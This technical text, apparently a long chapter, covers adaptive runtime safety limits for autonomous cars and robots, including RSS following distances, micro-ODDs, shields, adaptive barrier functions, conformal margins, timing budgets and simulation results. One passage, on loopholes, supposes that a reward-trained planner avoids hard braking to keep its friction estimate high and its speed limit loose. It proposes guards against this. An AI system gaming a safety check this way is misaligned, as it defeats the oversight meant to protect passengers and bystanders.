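Weather, road surface and vehicle condition combine in too many ways for a designer to analyse each one. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, propose dividing the operational design domain into smaller classes of conditions, which they call micro-ODDs. One class might cover dry, flat roads and another icy hills. Each class has fixed bounds on quantities such as braking strength, and the RSS following-distance formula gives the worst-case distance within those bounds. Intel, which helped develop RSS, funded the work.

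In their example, both cars are travelling at 25 m/s. The car behind takes 0.5 s to respond and may be accelerating at 0.3 g until then. The minimum gap depends on how hard each car can brake:

| Hardest braking of the car in front | Own braking at least 0.6 g | Own braking at least 0.3 g | Own braking at least 0.05 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 2.2 m | 25.7 m | 621.0 m |
| 0.6 g | 19.3 m | 78.8 m | 674.1 m |
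| 1.0 g | 40.5 m | 100.1 m | 695.3 m |

A single minimum following distance for all nine combinations would have to be almost 700 m, but with separate classes, a car on a good road can follow at about 40 m.

The 2.2 m gap also corrects the original RSS formula, which gives a gap of zero for that combination because the rear car can stop in a shorter distance than the front one. With no gap, the cars would collide before either had stopped, because the rear car is still accelerating during its response time while the front car is already slowing. Koopman and colleagues add a condition for such cases.

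The distance in each cell is safe only if the real conditions lie within the bounds of the active class. Koopman and colleagues base their design on this condition. They use probabilities only to choose the class, because putting them into the distance formula could remove much of the benefit of having a proof. When a ball rolls into the street, for example, the software should expect a child to follow and select a class with a very low speed. When temperatures are freezing after rain, it should select a class with scattered ice even if no sensor has detected any. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of this selection to future work.

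This lets engineers examine whether the class is right separately from the physics. But a car can be in the right class and still be too close to the vehicle ahead. A car following at 40.5 m when its guaranteed braking falls from 0.6 g to 0.3 g needs 100.1 m, almost 60 m more than it has. Koopman and colleagues list a sudden change in friction, such as a flash freeze or a cargo spill, among the events that break the assumptions of RSS. When there are signs of an approaching change, they propose switching early, for example by slowing before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing.

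### Handing over from one limit to the next

In some settings, the switch between limits can itself be proved safe. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) study a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves through an unknown space. Its runtime check, called a shield, has to change whenever the robot detects a new obstacle. Before the robot starts, they compute one shield for each possible obstacle. During operation, the robot combines the shields for the obstacles around it and keeps only the actions that all those shields allow.

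Combining shields can leave some states with no allowed action, for example when avoiding one obstacle requires turning left and avoiding another requires turning right. The algorithm removes those states, then any state from which the robot could no longer avoid them, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. With 20 possible obstacles, it needs 20 shields computed in advance, instead of the more than a million needed to cover every combination separately. The update took up to a few seconds per step in tests, so it would suit a slow robot better than a car.

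For the handover, the robot treats all space outside its sensor range as unsafe, so each shield keeps it within the area it can currently observe. The robot keeps using the old shield until it finds a new one whose safe set contains its current state. Corsi and colleagues prove that, under these rules, the robot stays safe and always has an allowed action.

This works because the obstacles are stationary. New information can show that unseen space is free, but no obstacle can appear in space the robot has already seen and used for its fallback. A drop in friction, however, makes some previously safe states unsafe. If the car kept the old limit until it met the new one, it would keep driving towards the obstacle at 25 m/s.

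### Limits that loosen as the machine learns

Adaptive barrier functions apply the barrier condition to a machine with unknown physical properties, such as drag, payload or friction. In the simplest designs, the check starts with a range of possible values and requires the machine to be safe for all of them. The limit loosens as measurements narrow the range. If friction may be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, a car with 55 m of clear road may travel at 18 m/s. Once the range has narrowed to 0.7 to 0.9, it may travel at 27 m/s.

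*Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020) describes narrowing the range by set membership identification, in which each update discards only the values that the new data contradict. The range therefore never grows, and the paper proves that the machine stays safe through the updates under this condition. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vanishing Conservativeness Under Persistency of Excitation* (Gutierrez and Hoagg, 2024) estimates the unknown values by least squares and computes a bound on the remaining error that never increases. The method's extra caution disappears completely only under persistent excitation, meaning that the machine keeps moving in ways that reveal the unknown values. Driving at a steady speed on a straight road gives very little information about a car's grip.

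Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, objects that many designs estimate the unknown values without regard to how close the machine is to danger. A temporary error near the boundary could cause a violation before the estimate settles. His learning rule uses the distance to the boundary directly, so the estimate changes fastest where a mistake would be most dangerous. He proves that the machine stays in the safe set without persistent excitation, provided the unknown values are constant and lie within a known bound. The proof still holds if that bound is wider than necessary, but not if it is too narrow to contain the values. The optimisation also places no limit on the command, although real brakes are limited in what they can deliver.

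Another approach compares the machine with a model of its desired behaviour that runs alongside it in software. The check keeps the model safe, an adaptive controller makes the machine follow the model, and a margin covers the difference between the two. In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025), the margin falls to zero as the difference disappears, again without persistent excitation. The machine must start with enough margin to cover the initial difference. In *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026), the limit also loosens as the difference shrinks. However, part of the margin depends on the assumed bounds on the unknown values and remains even when the machine follows the model perfectly.

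The proofs by Kamaldar and by Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy assume that the unknown properties stay constant. Kamaldar defends this for quantities such as payload or drag, which may not change much during a task. He says a design could treat slow changes as a small disturbance, but leaves a proof for slowly varying properties to future work. The assumption is much less plausible for road friction. Suppose set membership identification has narrowed the range to 0.75–0.85 on dry asphalt. On the slippery stretch, new data fit only values between 0.35 and 0.45. No value fits both ranges, so the software has to start again with a wide one. By then the check may have allowed a speed from which the car cannot stop in time.

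*LBA-CBF* (2026) aims to adapt faster by keeping a bank of candidate models, which might represent dry, wet and icy roads. The filter compares their predictions with recent measurements and enforces the safety condition for every candidate that is still plausible. A low tolerance for mismatch makes the filter drop candidates more easily, which gives the machine more freedom but may remove the candidate needed for safety. The guarantee requires that the bank contains a candidate that adequately represents the true safety condition, that the filter keeps this candidate at every step, and that some command satisfies all the enforced conditions at once. A small prediction error doesn't show that a candidate is adequate, because a model can predict gentle driving well and still be wrong about hard braking.

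Errors in the machine's estimate of its own position need separate treatment because they can grow as well as shrink. A robot that navigates by camera and motion sensors becomes less certain of its location until the next satellite fix. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the margin to the current bound on this error. To keep the machine within the original limit, one margin parameter must be at least as large as the possible position error multiplied by how strongly the command reacts to a change in the estimate. If the position may be wrong by 0.5 m and the speed command can change by 2 m/s for each metre, the parameter must be at least 1 m/s. If it is smaller, the proof guarantees only that the machine stays within a larger set, so it may cross the original limit by a bounded amount. During operation, the method sets the margin by testing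 a sample of positions within the error range. The sample can miss the worst position, so the margin may be too small.

Some engineers use "adaptive" in a different sense. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *TTCBF*, adjust how quickly a machine may approach the boundary of the safe set (the constant α in the example of the car and the obstacle) but leave the boundary itself unchanged. This affects how cautiously the machine moves, but it cannot correct a boundary that a car has calculated from the wrong friction.

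### Margins based on past errors

When nobody can give a hard bound on an error, a designer can set the margin from past errors. Conformal prediction does this without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. The designer collects n errors, such as the differences between actual and predicted stopping distance, and sorts them from smallest to largest. To keep the miss rate at or below ε, the designer sets the margin to the error at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 99 test stops and a permitted miss rate of 5%, this is the 95th smallest error. If the next stop takes place in the same conditions, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it exceeds the margin at most 5% of the time.

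The guarantee strictly requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. This no longer holds when operating conditions change. If all 99 test stops were on dry roads, the margin may be too small for almost every stop in the rain, although the calculation still gives 5%. The guarantee also covers only the average across all stops. Suppose 90% of stops are on dry roads and never exceed the margin, while half of the stops on wet roads do. The overall rate is exactly 5%, even though the margin is far too small for wet roads. A designer can calibrate each condition separately, but this requires enough data for each, and the car must recognise which condition it is in.

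Even a low miss rate adds up when checks are frequent. At 0.1% per check, a system that runs ten checks a second would average one miss every 100 seconds. A miss need not cause a collision, but this figure is far from proof that the car is safe for a whole journey. Some versions of the method widen the margin after each miss and narrow it after each success, which can keep the long-run miss rate near its target even when conditions shift. However, a car that has just reached ice may crash on the first miss, before the margin has widened.

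### How a hazardous action can get through

A wrong estimate is the most direct cause of a loophole. If the car estimates friction at 0.8 when it is really 0.4, the check allows 29 m/s with 55 m of clear road, although only 21 m/s is safe. The designer can base the limit on the lowest plausible friction instead of the most likely value, and widen the plausible range again as the evidence gets older. Koopman and colleagues suggest that the car could also apply its brakes occasionally to test them, but add that balancing this testing against its drawbacks may need much more work.

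A common-cause failure can also loosen a limit. Suppose a dirty camera makes a wet road look dry. The planner proposes a higher speed, and the check raises the limit because it takes its friction estimate from the same image. To prevent this, the check can require evidence from a different kind of sensor, such as wheel slip or air temperature, before it loosens the limit. How much this helps depends on how independent the sensors' errors are. If each of two sensors wrongly indicates a dry road once in a thousand cases, and their errors are independent, both are wrong once in a million. If a tenth of the errors have a shared cause, both are wrong about once in ten thousand, a hundred times as often.

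A learned planner might also drift towards states where the limits are looser. If training rewards short journey times and hard braking tends to lower the friction estimate, the planner could learn to avoid hard braking wherever it can, which keeps the estimate high and the speed limit loose. This could happen without any intent to cheat, because training favours whatever led to faster journeys. There is little direct evidence for this loophole, and the argument rests mainly on how learning from rewards works. Guarding against it takes little effort, though, so it still seems sensible to base the limit on measurements that the planner cannot influence, and to record whether the machine spends increasing time under the loosest limits.

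Rapid switching is a risk wherever a limit changes at a threshold. Suppose the friction estimate hovers around 0.6, and the car switches between a limit of 29 m/s above that value and 21 m/s below it. Accelerating at 3 m/s² for one second under the loose limit takes the car from 21 to 24 m/s. If the true friction is 0.4, this adds 17 m to its stopping distance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes a related problem near the edge of the safe set, where small fluctuations turn constraints on and off, making commands jerky and wearing out actuators. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses two thresholds, for example loosening the limit above 0.7 and tightening it below 0.6. A dwell time like the one in Simplex designs also helps, but only for loosening. If the software had to keep a loose limit for two seconds, a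 car at 25 m/s would travel 50 m before the limit could tighten.

Many small relaxations of a limit can add up to a large one. Suppose a rule lets the software raise its assumed friction by up to 2% per update. At ten updates a second, the value can double from 0.4 to 0.8 in 35 updates, or 3.5 s. Set membership identification also loosens the limit in small steps, but it cannot loosen the limit too far as long as the true value stays in the range. The 2% rule lacks this protection because it does not depend on the true friction. The designer should therefore compare each new limit with a fixed reference, not with the previous limit, and cap the total change.

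### How far the countermeasures go

The friction example also gives a rough test of the general countermeasures, one of which is an outer limit that stays fixed whatever the sensors indicate. If the designer sets it for a friction of 0.6, the car may travel at up to 25 m/s with 55 m of clear road. When the software estimates friction at 0.8 and the true value is 0.4, the car hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s instead of 21 m/s, with half the energy. To prevent the crash entirely, the designer would have to set the limit for a friction of 0.4, and then the car would gain nothing from adapting.

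Tightening a limit quickly and loosening it slowly works well against noisy estimates and rapid switching, because a brief false reading of good grip ends before it can take effect. A persistent fault still loosens the limit, but more slowly. Even quick tightening comes too late for a car already travelling at 25 m/s when the friction drops. If a false reading of poor grip triggers the tightening, it causes a false intervention.

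Requiring independent evidence before loosening a limit protects against errors from a single sensor, such as a dirty camera. In practice, any one sensor could tighten the limit, but several would have to agree before it was loosened. This rule causes more false interventions, because one faulty sensor can keep the machine slow. It also doesn't protect against the road changing a moment after all the sensors have read it correctly.

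The remaining countermeasure is a fallback that works under both the old and the new limit. Before releasing a command, the check confirms that the machine could still reach safety if the limit tightened immediately afterwards. The induction for fixed limits then holds across the switch, provided that the check covers the new conditions. The check must also extend far enough ahead. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) notes that a braking fallback gives lasting safety only if the checked period is longer than the stopping time under maximum braking. From 25 m/s, a car needs 3.2 s to stop at a friction coefficient of 0.8 and 6.4 s at 0.4, so a filter that checks only four seconds ahead would be adequate on a dry road but not on a slippery one.

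For a car that can only brake, this countermeasure again limits the speed to 21 m/s when the drop can come without warning. Swerving might allow a higher speed, but it helps less than it seems to on a slippery road because, as Koopman and colleagues point out, turning leaves less grip for braking. A reliable warning, such as the guaranteed 25 m of dry road, helps more. Gao and colleagues likewise include enough lead time for sensing and switching delays among the conditions for safe switching.

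### Worst-case limits or current conditions

A fixed worst-case limit has the advantage of needing no estimate of current conditions, so there is no friction estimator that can be wrong, no threshold to switch at and no looser limit for a planner to exploit. A proof that covers the worst case also covers every milder one, including sudden changes between them. Researchers who work on adaptive limits concede part of this. Kamaldar calls worst-case methods theoretically rigorous and criticizes separate estimators because they can cause violations while they are still learning. Koopman and colleagues agree that conservative values may reduce the risk of a crash.

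They object that such a car may be of little use. A following distance of a kilometre might suit an icy hill, but other drivers are unlikely to tolerate it on a warm summer day. They also describe a case in which even a very large gap fails. The car in front slides down an icy valley road and partly up the other side, then slides back into the car behind, which has meanwhile slid to the bottom. So a fixed limit still depends on someone's judgement of which worst cases to include.

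Kamaldar adds that an overly cautious check can reject every command even when a safe one exists. Suppose another car cuts in and stops, leaving 55 m of clear road in front of a car travelling at 25 m/s. If the road is dry, the car can stop in 40 m, but a check that always assumes a friction coefficient of 0.4 finds no safe action, and its safety proof no longer applies. The car should still brake as hard as it can, but the designer has to provide for that separately.

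The strength of each case depends on what changes and how suddenly. A robot arm that picks up a load of unknown weight is close to what the adaptive proofs assume, because the weight stays constant until the robot puts the load down. Road friction can halve within a metre, and the adaptive proofs offer little there without reliable warning. Koopman and colleagues propose starting with cautious limits almost everywhere, for example keeping a car below 20 km/h, where it can stop quickly and collisions with pedestrians are less often fatal. Engineers would then add faster classes for common conditions one at a time, validating each before adding it. This limits how much can go wrong at each stage, but each new class adds transitions into and out of it that the proof for the class does not cover.

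## How long a check takes and how much time the machine has

The friction examples above left out reaction time. A car travelling at 25 m/s covers 2.5 cm in a millisecond and 2.5 m in 100 ms, so any delay between a change on the road and the first braking force lengthens the stop. A runtime check adds to this delay, and how much that matters depends on how long the other stages take.

### From the sensor to standstill

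If a car's camera delivers 20 pictures a second, an obstacle that appears just after one picture stays invisible for up to 50 ms. The planner may need another 100 ms, the budget in the Autoware simulations described earlier. In recorded city traffic, Pek and Althoff's check took on average 20.1 ms to predict other road users' movements and 16.1 ms to plan a fail-safe trajectory. They assumed that the brakes take 0.3 s to respond. Braking on a dry road then takes 3.2 s, as calculated earlier.

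*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) gives timings for a learned robot-arm filter that reads camera images and a written constraint, such as "avoid the milk box". In the paper's gripping tasks, a simulated arm takes 20 commands a second and moves up to 5 cm per command along each axis, or 1 m/s. The filter has a fast version and a slow one. The table combines these figures with the 8 ms command interval of the FANUC arm mentioned earlier. The camera rate, the arm's braking at 5 m/s² and all the figures for the surgical instrument are assumptions chosen to show the proportions.

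| Stage | Car at 25 m/s | Factory arm at 1 m/s | Surgical instrument at 20 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next picture | 50 ms, 1.25 m | 50 ms, 5 cm | 50 ms, 1 mm |
| Planning | 100 ms, 2.5 m | Under 1 ms | None, because the surgeon supplies the movement |
| Check | 36 ms, 0.9 m | 43 ms, 4.3 cm (slow version 220 ms, 22 cm) | 2 ms, 0.04 mm |
| Command takes effect | 300 ms, 7.5 m | 8 ms, 0.8 cm | 1 ms, 0.02 mm |
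| Braking | 3.2 s, 40 m | 200 ms, 10 cm | 20 ms, 0.2 mm |
| Total | 3.7 s, 52 m | 0.30 s, 20 cm (slow version 0.48 s, 38 cm) | 73 ms, 1.3 mm |

For the car, braking accounts for more than three quarters of the total distance and the check for less than 2%. Driving 1 m/s slower would shorten the total by 3.6 m, four times as much as reducing the check time to zero. Braking takes up a smaller share at low speed, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance covered during a delay grows in proportion to speed. Below about 27 km/h, this car travels farther during the delays than during braking. The budget leaves out the time that software needs to recognise objects in the picture, which adds 2.5 m for every 100 ms at 25 m/s.

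The choice of check greatly affects how far the arm travels before it stops. With the slow version, the arm travels more than twice as far during the check as it does while braking.

The surgical instrument is light and slow, so it stops quickly, and the system spends most of the available time waiting for a camera image. Joint sensors can take readings far more often than a camera, so a limit on the instrument's speed or position could take effect within a few milliseconds, while a limit that depends on where the tissue is has to wait for an image. The check also delays every movement it allows, so a slow check would make the instrument lag behind the surgeon's hand throughout the operation.

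### Published check times

Two other studies timed their checks in detail. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter for learned cruise control, with a margin based on past prediction errors. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) used a one-tenth-scale racing car and a check that computes everywhere the car could be during the next second and looks for overlaps with obstacles.

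| Check | Hardware | Sample | Statistic | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise-control filter alone (Zhou and colleagues) | One host computer, on its CPU | 27,000 steps in 54 simulated drives | Mean | 1.59 ms |
| The same filter with the driving policy and updates | Same | Same | Mean | 1.99 ms |
| | | | 95th percentile, averaged over drives | 2.78 ms |
| Language-conditioned filter, fast version (Tabbara and colleagues) | H100 data-centre GPU | 100 steps for each task | Mean | 43 to 44 ms |
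| The same filter, slow version | Same | Same | Mean | 219 to 226 ms |
| Reachability at 1 m/s with 25 ms allowed (Musau and colleagues) | Jetson TX2, a small computer on the car | 30 runs of one minute | Mean | 9.4 ms |
| | | | Longest time in each run, averaged | 31.6 ms |
| Fail-safe trajectories, staged tests (Pek and Althoff) | Intel i7 in a BMW, slowed to 1.2 GHz | Three scenarios | One figure for each | 13, 26 and 23 ms |
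| Fail-safe trajectories, recorded traffic | Not specified | City and country driving | Mean | 36 ms |

None of these figures is a proven worst case, and they can't be used to rank the methods because the checks do different amounts of work. The cruise-control filter receives the exact state from the simulator as just five numbers and chooses a single value for braking or acceleration. The language-conditioned filter starts from camera images. It takes 42 of its 43 ms to convert the images and the written constraint into a form it can use, and less than half a millisecond to score an action. The other checks leave perception to separate software.

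The slow version generates up to 200 candidate actions, scores them and picks the safe one closest to the original proposal. At 20 commands a second, the filter has 50 ms for each, but the slow version takes more than four times that, which Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Their simulator waited for the filter, so the delay didn't affect their safety results. A real arm would need its next four commands before the filter had finished checking the first. The researchers suggest generating fewer candidates or training a network to output the closest safe action directly. The fast version already runs within 50 ms, but it replaces an unsafe proposal with the filter's own preferred action, which may be further from what the task needs.

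Adapting a limit doesn't have to make a check slower. The cruise-control filter normally checks a proposal against at most four of its eight candidate models of the car. In a separate timing test on a server, it averaged 2.43 ms per simulated step, including the simulator's own work, compared with 3.09 ms for a non-adaptive filter that always used all eight. The two programs differ in other ways, so using fewer models may not account for all of the time saved. When the filter's predictions suddenly become poor, it returns to using all eight models, which probably makes the check slower just when conditions have changed.

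### Why an average is no guarantee

A 95th percentile of 2.78 ms means that one step in 20 can take longer, by an unknown amount. The cruise-control filter runs ten times a second, so this could happen once every two seconds. The filter has plenty of time, since each step allows 100 ms and even the slowest of the 54 drives averaged only about 3.2 ms per step. A pause caused by another program could still use up the remaining time.

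The small racing car had less time to spare. At 1 m/s, its check missed the 25 ms limit in 0.03% of cases, or about once every three minutes at 20 checks a second. With a 10 ms limit, the check took 5.6 ms on average but missed 1.6% of its deadlines, about one every three seconds.

Computing time can also depend on the surroundings. The check took longer on average on a laptop running the simulated car than on the much weaker computer in the real one. Musau and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the real track, where the check often found a possible collision and stopped early. Times measured on one track may therefore not hold on another, and a test on a track crowded with obstacles may miss the slowest cases.

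Worst-case execution time is the longest that a computation can take on given hardware. Static analysis calculates it from the program and a model of the processor. The analyst proves the most times each loop can repeat, finds the slowest path through the program and adds up the longest possible time for each instruction on that path. For example, the optimiser in the cruise-control filter stops after at most 40 rounds, so if someone could prove that a round never takes more than 0.1 ms, it would be certain to finish within 4 ms.

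Modern processors make it difficult to prove an upper limit on how long a check takes. Reading a number might take 1 nanosecond from fast memory close to the processor and 100 from main memory. Unless analysts can show that the number will be in fast memory, they have to assume 100. The resulting limit is safe but may be many times longer than the check ever takes in practice.

The alternative is to run the program in many situations, record the longest time and add a margin. This is easier, but the tests may miss the true worst case. Musau and colleagues used the longest observed time as a rough substitute for the worst case because their car ran on ROS, a common robot software framework. Its many interacting programs made a full analysis too difficult.

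Even a proven execution time covers only the program's own work. If a check needs up to 5 ms, and two more urgent programs can each interrupt it once, one for 2 ms and the other for 3 ms, it may take 10 ms to finish. A real-time operating system lets engineers set priorities and calculate such delays in advance. The racing car used ordinary Linux, which offers much weaker control over these delays.

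### Slow proposals, fast checks

Large models are usually too slow to produce every motor command. Designers therefore use the model to plan a path or a series of movements, and run a small check in every control cycle. If a car's planner delivers ten paths a second and the check runs 100 times a second, each path is checked about ten times, each time with newer measurements. At 25 m/s, the car travels 2.5 m between paths but only 25 cm between checks. If a pedestrian steps out just after the planner has finished, the check can reject the rest of the path without waiting for a new one.

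Gao and colleagues point out that slow planning and rapid correction can work together only if their outputs stay consistent. A robot that keeps moving while it computes its next actions also needs a rule for when to replace the earlier sequence of actions in response to new observations.

The scoring step in the language-conditioned filter could run about 2,000 times a second, but it also needs fresh data. Until the filter had processed the next image, every score would be based on the previous one.

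An adaptive limit adds a third rate, the rate at which the limit itself changes. The cruise-control filter checks every command but updates its margin only every ten steps, or once a second. It sets the margin from roughly the 90th percentile of its last 100 prediction errors. Once it has 100 errors, about ten large ones have to accumulate before the margin rises. That takes a second, and the next update may be almost another second away. At 25 m/s, the car travels 25 to 50 m in that time, compared with 4 cm while the filter computes a check. After a large error, the filter brings back all eight candidate models, which should give some protection sooner. Using fewer past errors would also speed up the response, but a few unusual readings could then move the limit.

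The language-conditioned filter avoids the third rate by processing the written constraint together with every picture, which takes 42 ms each time. A new instruction therefore applies from the next check.

### When a check is late

A late check may approve a command for a situation that no longer exists. To prevent this, engineers timestamp each measurement, and the check allows for its age. If a car travelling at 25 m/s measured a stationary obstacle 60 m away 200 ms ago, the obstacle is now 55 m away. An oncoming car measured at the same distance and travelling at the same speed would now be 50 m away. Beyond a set age, the check should treat the measurement as missing.

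A watchdog timer detects when the check stops responding. It is a counter, preferably in separate hardware, that the check has to reset every cycle. If the counter runs out, the watchdog triggers the fallback. With a limit of 30 ms, a car at 25 m/s travels up to 75 cm before this happens. A shorter limit would trigger the fallback sooner but cause more false interventions, because a single slow cycle could exceed it. A watchdog cannot detect a fault if the check resets the counter on time but uses sensor data that has stopped updating.

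The machine's behavior while it waits also matters. The Panda arm, for example, can keep accelerating for 20 ms before it ends the session. At 5 m/s², its hand gains another 0.1 m/s in that time.

Refusal by default means that the machine carries out a command only after the check has approved it. The cruise-control filter applies full braking whenever its optimiser fails to return a valid command. In one test of 90,000 steps, with sharp braking and stop-and-go traffic ahead, it did this in 1,241 steps. In 433 of those, a permitted command existed but the optimiser failed to find it. The gap to the car in front stayed within its limit in all 433 steps, but these failures occurred on average once every 21 seconds of simulated driving.

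A precomputed fallback can be gentler. In one of the recorded drives, the optimiser used by Pek and Althoff failed in about 14 of 6,157 attempts to find a new fail-safe trajectory. When this happens, the car follows the stored trajectory, so the safety proof still holds. Before planning a swerve, the system also checks for obvious contradictions, such as a position that would have to be both left and right of an obstacle. If it finds one, it skips the planning and uses the stored trajectory. But if an adaptive limit has tightened since that trajectory was stored because the road is wet, the trajectory may rely on braking that is no longer available.

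Some algorithms can stop early and still give a valid answer. The racing car's check begins by dividing the next second into ten steps, which gives a rough overestimate of where the car could go. While time remains, it halves the step length and repeats the calculation. Each pass takes about twice as long as the last, so the software can estimate whether another will fit. Every completed pass covers all the positions that the car model allows, so less computing time leads to more false interventions instead of missed collisions. Musau and colleagues chose to fit in as many passes as possible and accepted that the final one would sometimes finish late.

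### Why a proof in continuous time may not hold

In the barrier-function example above, a car travelling at 10 m/s needed 10 m to stop and had a measured gap of 12 m, leaving 2 m to spare. If the measurement is 0.3 s old, the car has since moved 3 m, so the obstacle is only 9 m away and the car can no longer stop in time. The proof assumed that the check has the current state and that its commands take effect at once. If the brakes took another 0.3 s to respond, the car would travel another 3 m before slowing. Running the check more often does not solve this, because even 1,000 checks a second would calculate the wrong distance from old data.

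The time between checks, which caused the collision with the wall in the earlier example, adds to this delay. If T is the length of a cycle and τ is the longest total delay in sensing, computing and braking, a corrected formula for the spare distance is

h = d − v(τ + T) − v²/(2b)

provided that the car does not accelerate in the meantime. If it might, the designer has to include the extra distance and speed, as the RSS formula does with its response time. In the car's time budget, the stages before braking add up to 486 ms, just within the 0.5 s used in the RSS examples. Replacing the 36 ms check with one that takes 220 ms would raise the total to 670 ms. For the two cars travelling at 20 m/s in the earlier example, the minimum gap would then grow from 43 m to about 50 m. A car that still kept only 43 m would satisfy its programmed rule, but the proof would no longer cover it.

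The delay in such a formula has to be an upper bound, so worst-case execution time matters for the proof as well as the software. The 486 ms figure can't be used as an upper bound because it includes an average check time and an assumed brake response.

A designer can recover some of the lost distance by predicting the state the machine will be in when a new command takes effect, and testing the command against that state. This works fairly well for the machine's own movement, because the software has a record of the commands it has already sent. People's movement is harder to predict. A pedestrian who can accelerate at 3 m/s² may be up to 35 cm from the expected position after 486 ms, and the check has to allow for that whole range.

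## Simulation and laboratory tests of adaptive checks

Experiments on adaptive checks usually measure how often a machine gets into danger with and without the check, and how much of its work it still completes. Most take place in simulation, where researchers can repeat an emergency hundreds of times without hurting anyone. The most useful comparison, which several studies omit, is with a limit fixed for the worst conditions, because a designer who distrusts the machine's estimates would choose that limit instead.

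### Reading the road from a camera image

In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) let a vision-language model set a car's safety limits in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Every two seconds, the model labels the road surface (dry, wet or snow), weather, time of day and street lighting from the front camera image. A table converts the road surface label to a friction coefficient of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, and the other labels to a visibility score. The system uses the friction coefficient to calculate an RSS following distance and adds a margin when visibility is poor.

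The friction value also limits braking and cornering together, because both use the same tyre grip. The combined acceleration, √(braking² + cornering²), may not exceed μg, which is 1.96 m/s² on snow. In a bend with a radius of 100 m, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 1.93 m/s² of cornering acceleration to follow the curve, which leaves less than 0.4 m/s² for braking. At 40 km/h it could brake at 1.5 m/s².

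In the main test, a car ahead travelling at 40 to 90 km/h braked hard to a stop. Each controller drove 18 runs in each of three conditions. A run counted as successful if the following car stayed in its lane and stopped at a safe distance.

| Controller | Dry, day | Wet, heavy rain, night | Snow, clear night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive limits | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 of 54 |
| Limits fixed for a dry road and good visibility | 18 | 17 | 9 | 44 of 54 |
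| Language model adjusts the planner's settings, not its limits | 18 | 14 | 9 | 41 of 54 |
| Planner without these limits | 18 | 9 | 1 | 28 of 54 |

On snow, the car with fixed dry-road limits usually kept enough distance from the car ahead, but it braked and steered harder than the surface allowed and slid out of its lane. In a separate test on snow without a car ahead, the fixed-limit car completed 6 of 18 runs, while the adaptive car completed all 18. The adaptive car averaged 44 km/h on snow and 59 km/h on a dry road, where it was as fast as the fixed-limit car. When following a car at a steady speed, the adaptive car widened its average gap from 24 m on a clear day to 48 m on an unlit night.

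As expected, these results show that a limit set for good weather fails on snow. A limit fixed for snow might also have completed all 54 runs, though with slow driving on dry roads, but the study didn't test one. The evidence for adapting to visibility is weaker. In rain at night, the version that adapted only to friction failed one run out of 18 and the full version failed none, although the full version also kept a longer minimum time to collision (4.8 s instead of 2.9 s). The design in the third row of the table was at a disadvantage because it originally controlled only speed. Yang and colleagues added a simple steering controller, and all nine of the design's failures on snow were lane departures.

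Yang and colleagues build the limits into the optimisation that plans the car's movements, so no separate runtime check would catch a fault in that software. They suggest adding a runtime monitor in future work.

The labels are probably much more reliable in the simulator than they would be on a real road. Without extra training, the model got all four labels right in 42.5% of test images. After training on 8,448 images from CARLA, it reached 98.3% on other CARLA images. It still got the road surface wrong in 0.6% of them, which would mean a wrong label about every six minutes at one image every two seconds, if the errors were independent. The accuracy figure counts all mistakes equally, but mistaking snow for a dry road creates a loophole, while mistaking a dry road for snow only slows the car. The road surface also never changed during a run, so the test leaves out the sudden loss of grip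 that the adaptive proofs cannot handle without a warning.

### A case where the fixed limit was safer

Zhou and colleagues tested a worst-case limit and found it safer than their adaptive one. They ran 12 cruise controllers, 11 of which were learned, in a normal car, a heavier car, a car on a slope, and a heavier car with weaker actuators on a slope. The car ahead either braked once or drove in stop-and-go traffic. Each combination was run from 25 starting positions, for a total of 2,400 drives of up to 50 seconds. A drive counted as safe if the car never collided and always kept a gap of at least 3 m plus the distance it covers in 1.5 s.

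| Check | Safe drives | Commands changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,001 (41.7%) | 0% |
| Barrier function with one fixed model of the car | 1,785 (74.4%) | 8.1% |
| Adaptive margin and choice of models | 2,262 (94.3%) | 6.6% |
| Larger fixed margin, all eight models | 2,287 (95.3%) | 6.8% |
| Barrier function that must hold for all eight models | 2,375 (99.0%) | 8.0% |

Without a check, 904 drives ended in a collision, but none did with any of the checks in the table. The worst-case check in the last row changed slightly more commands than the adaptive one, but its corrections were a little smaller on average and the ride was a little smoother.

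The test suited the worst-case check because the car's true weight, slope and actuator strength always matched one of the eight models. The conditions also differed much less than dry asphalt and snow do. For example, the heavier car weighed only 20% more than the normal one. If the worst case is known and close to normal conditions, allowing for it reduces performance only slightly, which leaves little for an adaptive limit to improve. In another test, a fixed margin chosen on practice drives kept 162 of 180 drives safe and the adaptive version kept 158 safe, a difference too small to show which is better. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their evidence does not show that adapting during operation is always better.

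Their data also show how a conformal margin can fail in an emergency. They set the initial margin at 0.092, based on 500 prediction errors under normal conditions. The predictor assumes the car ahead keeps its speed. If that car brakes at 4 m/s², its speed changes by 0.4 m/s in one 0.1 s step, so the error jumps to about 0.40, more than four times the margin. In one set of tests, 97% of the errors above the margin came while the car ahead was braking or accelerating. A margin can therefore fail during emergency braking, when it is most needed, even if it covers more than 90% of single steps.

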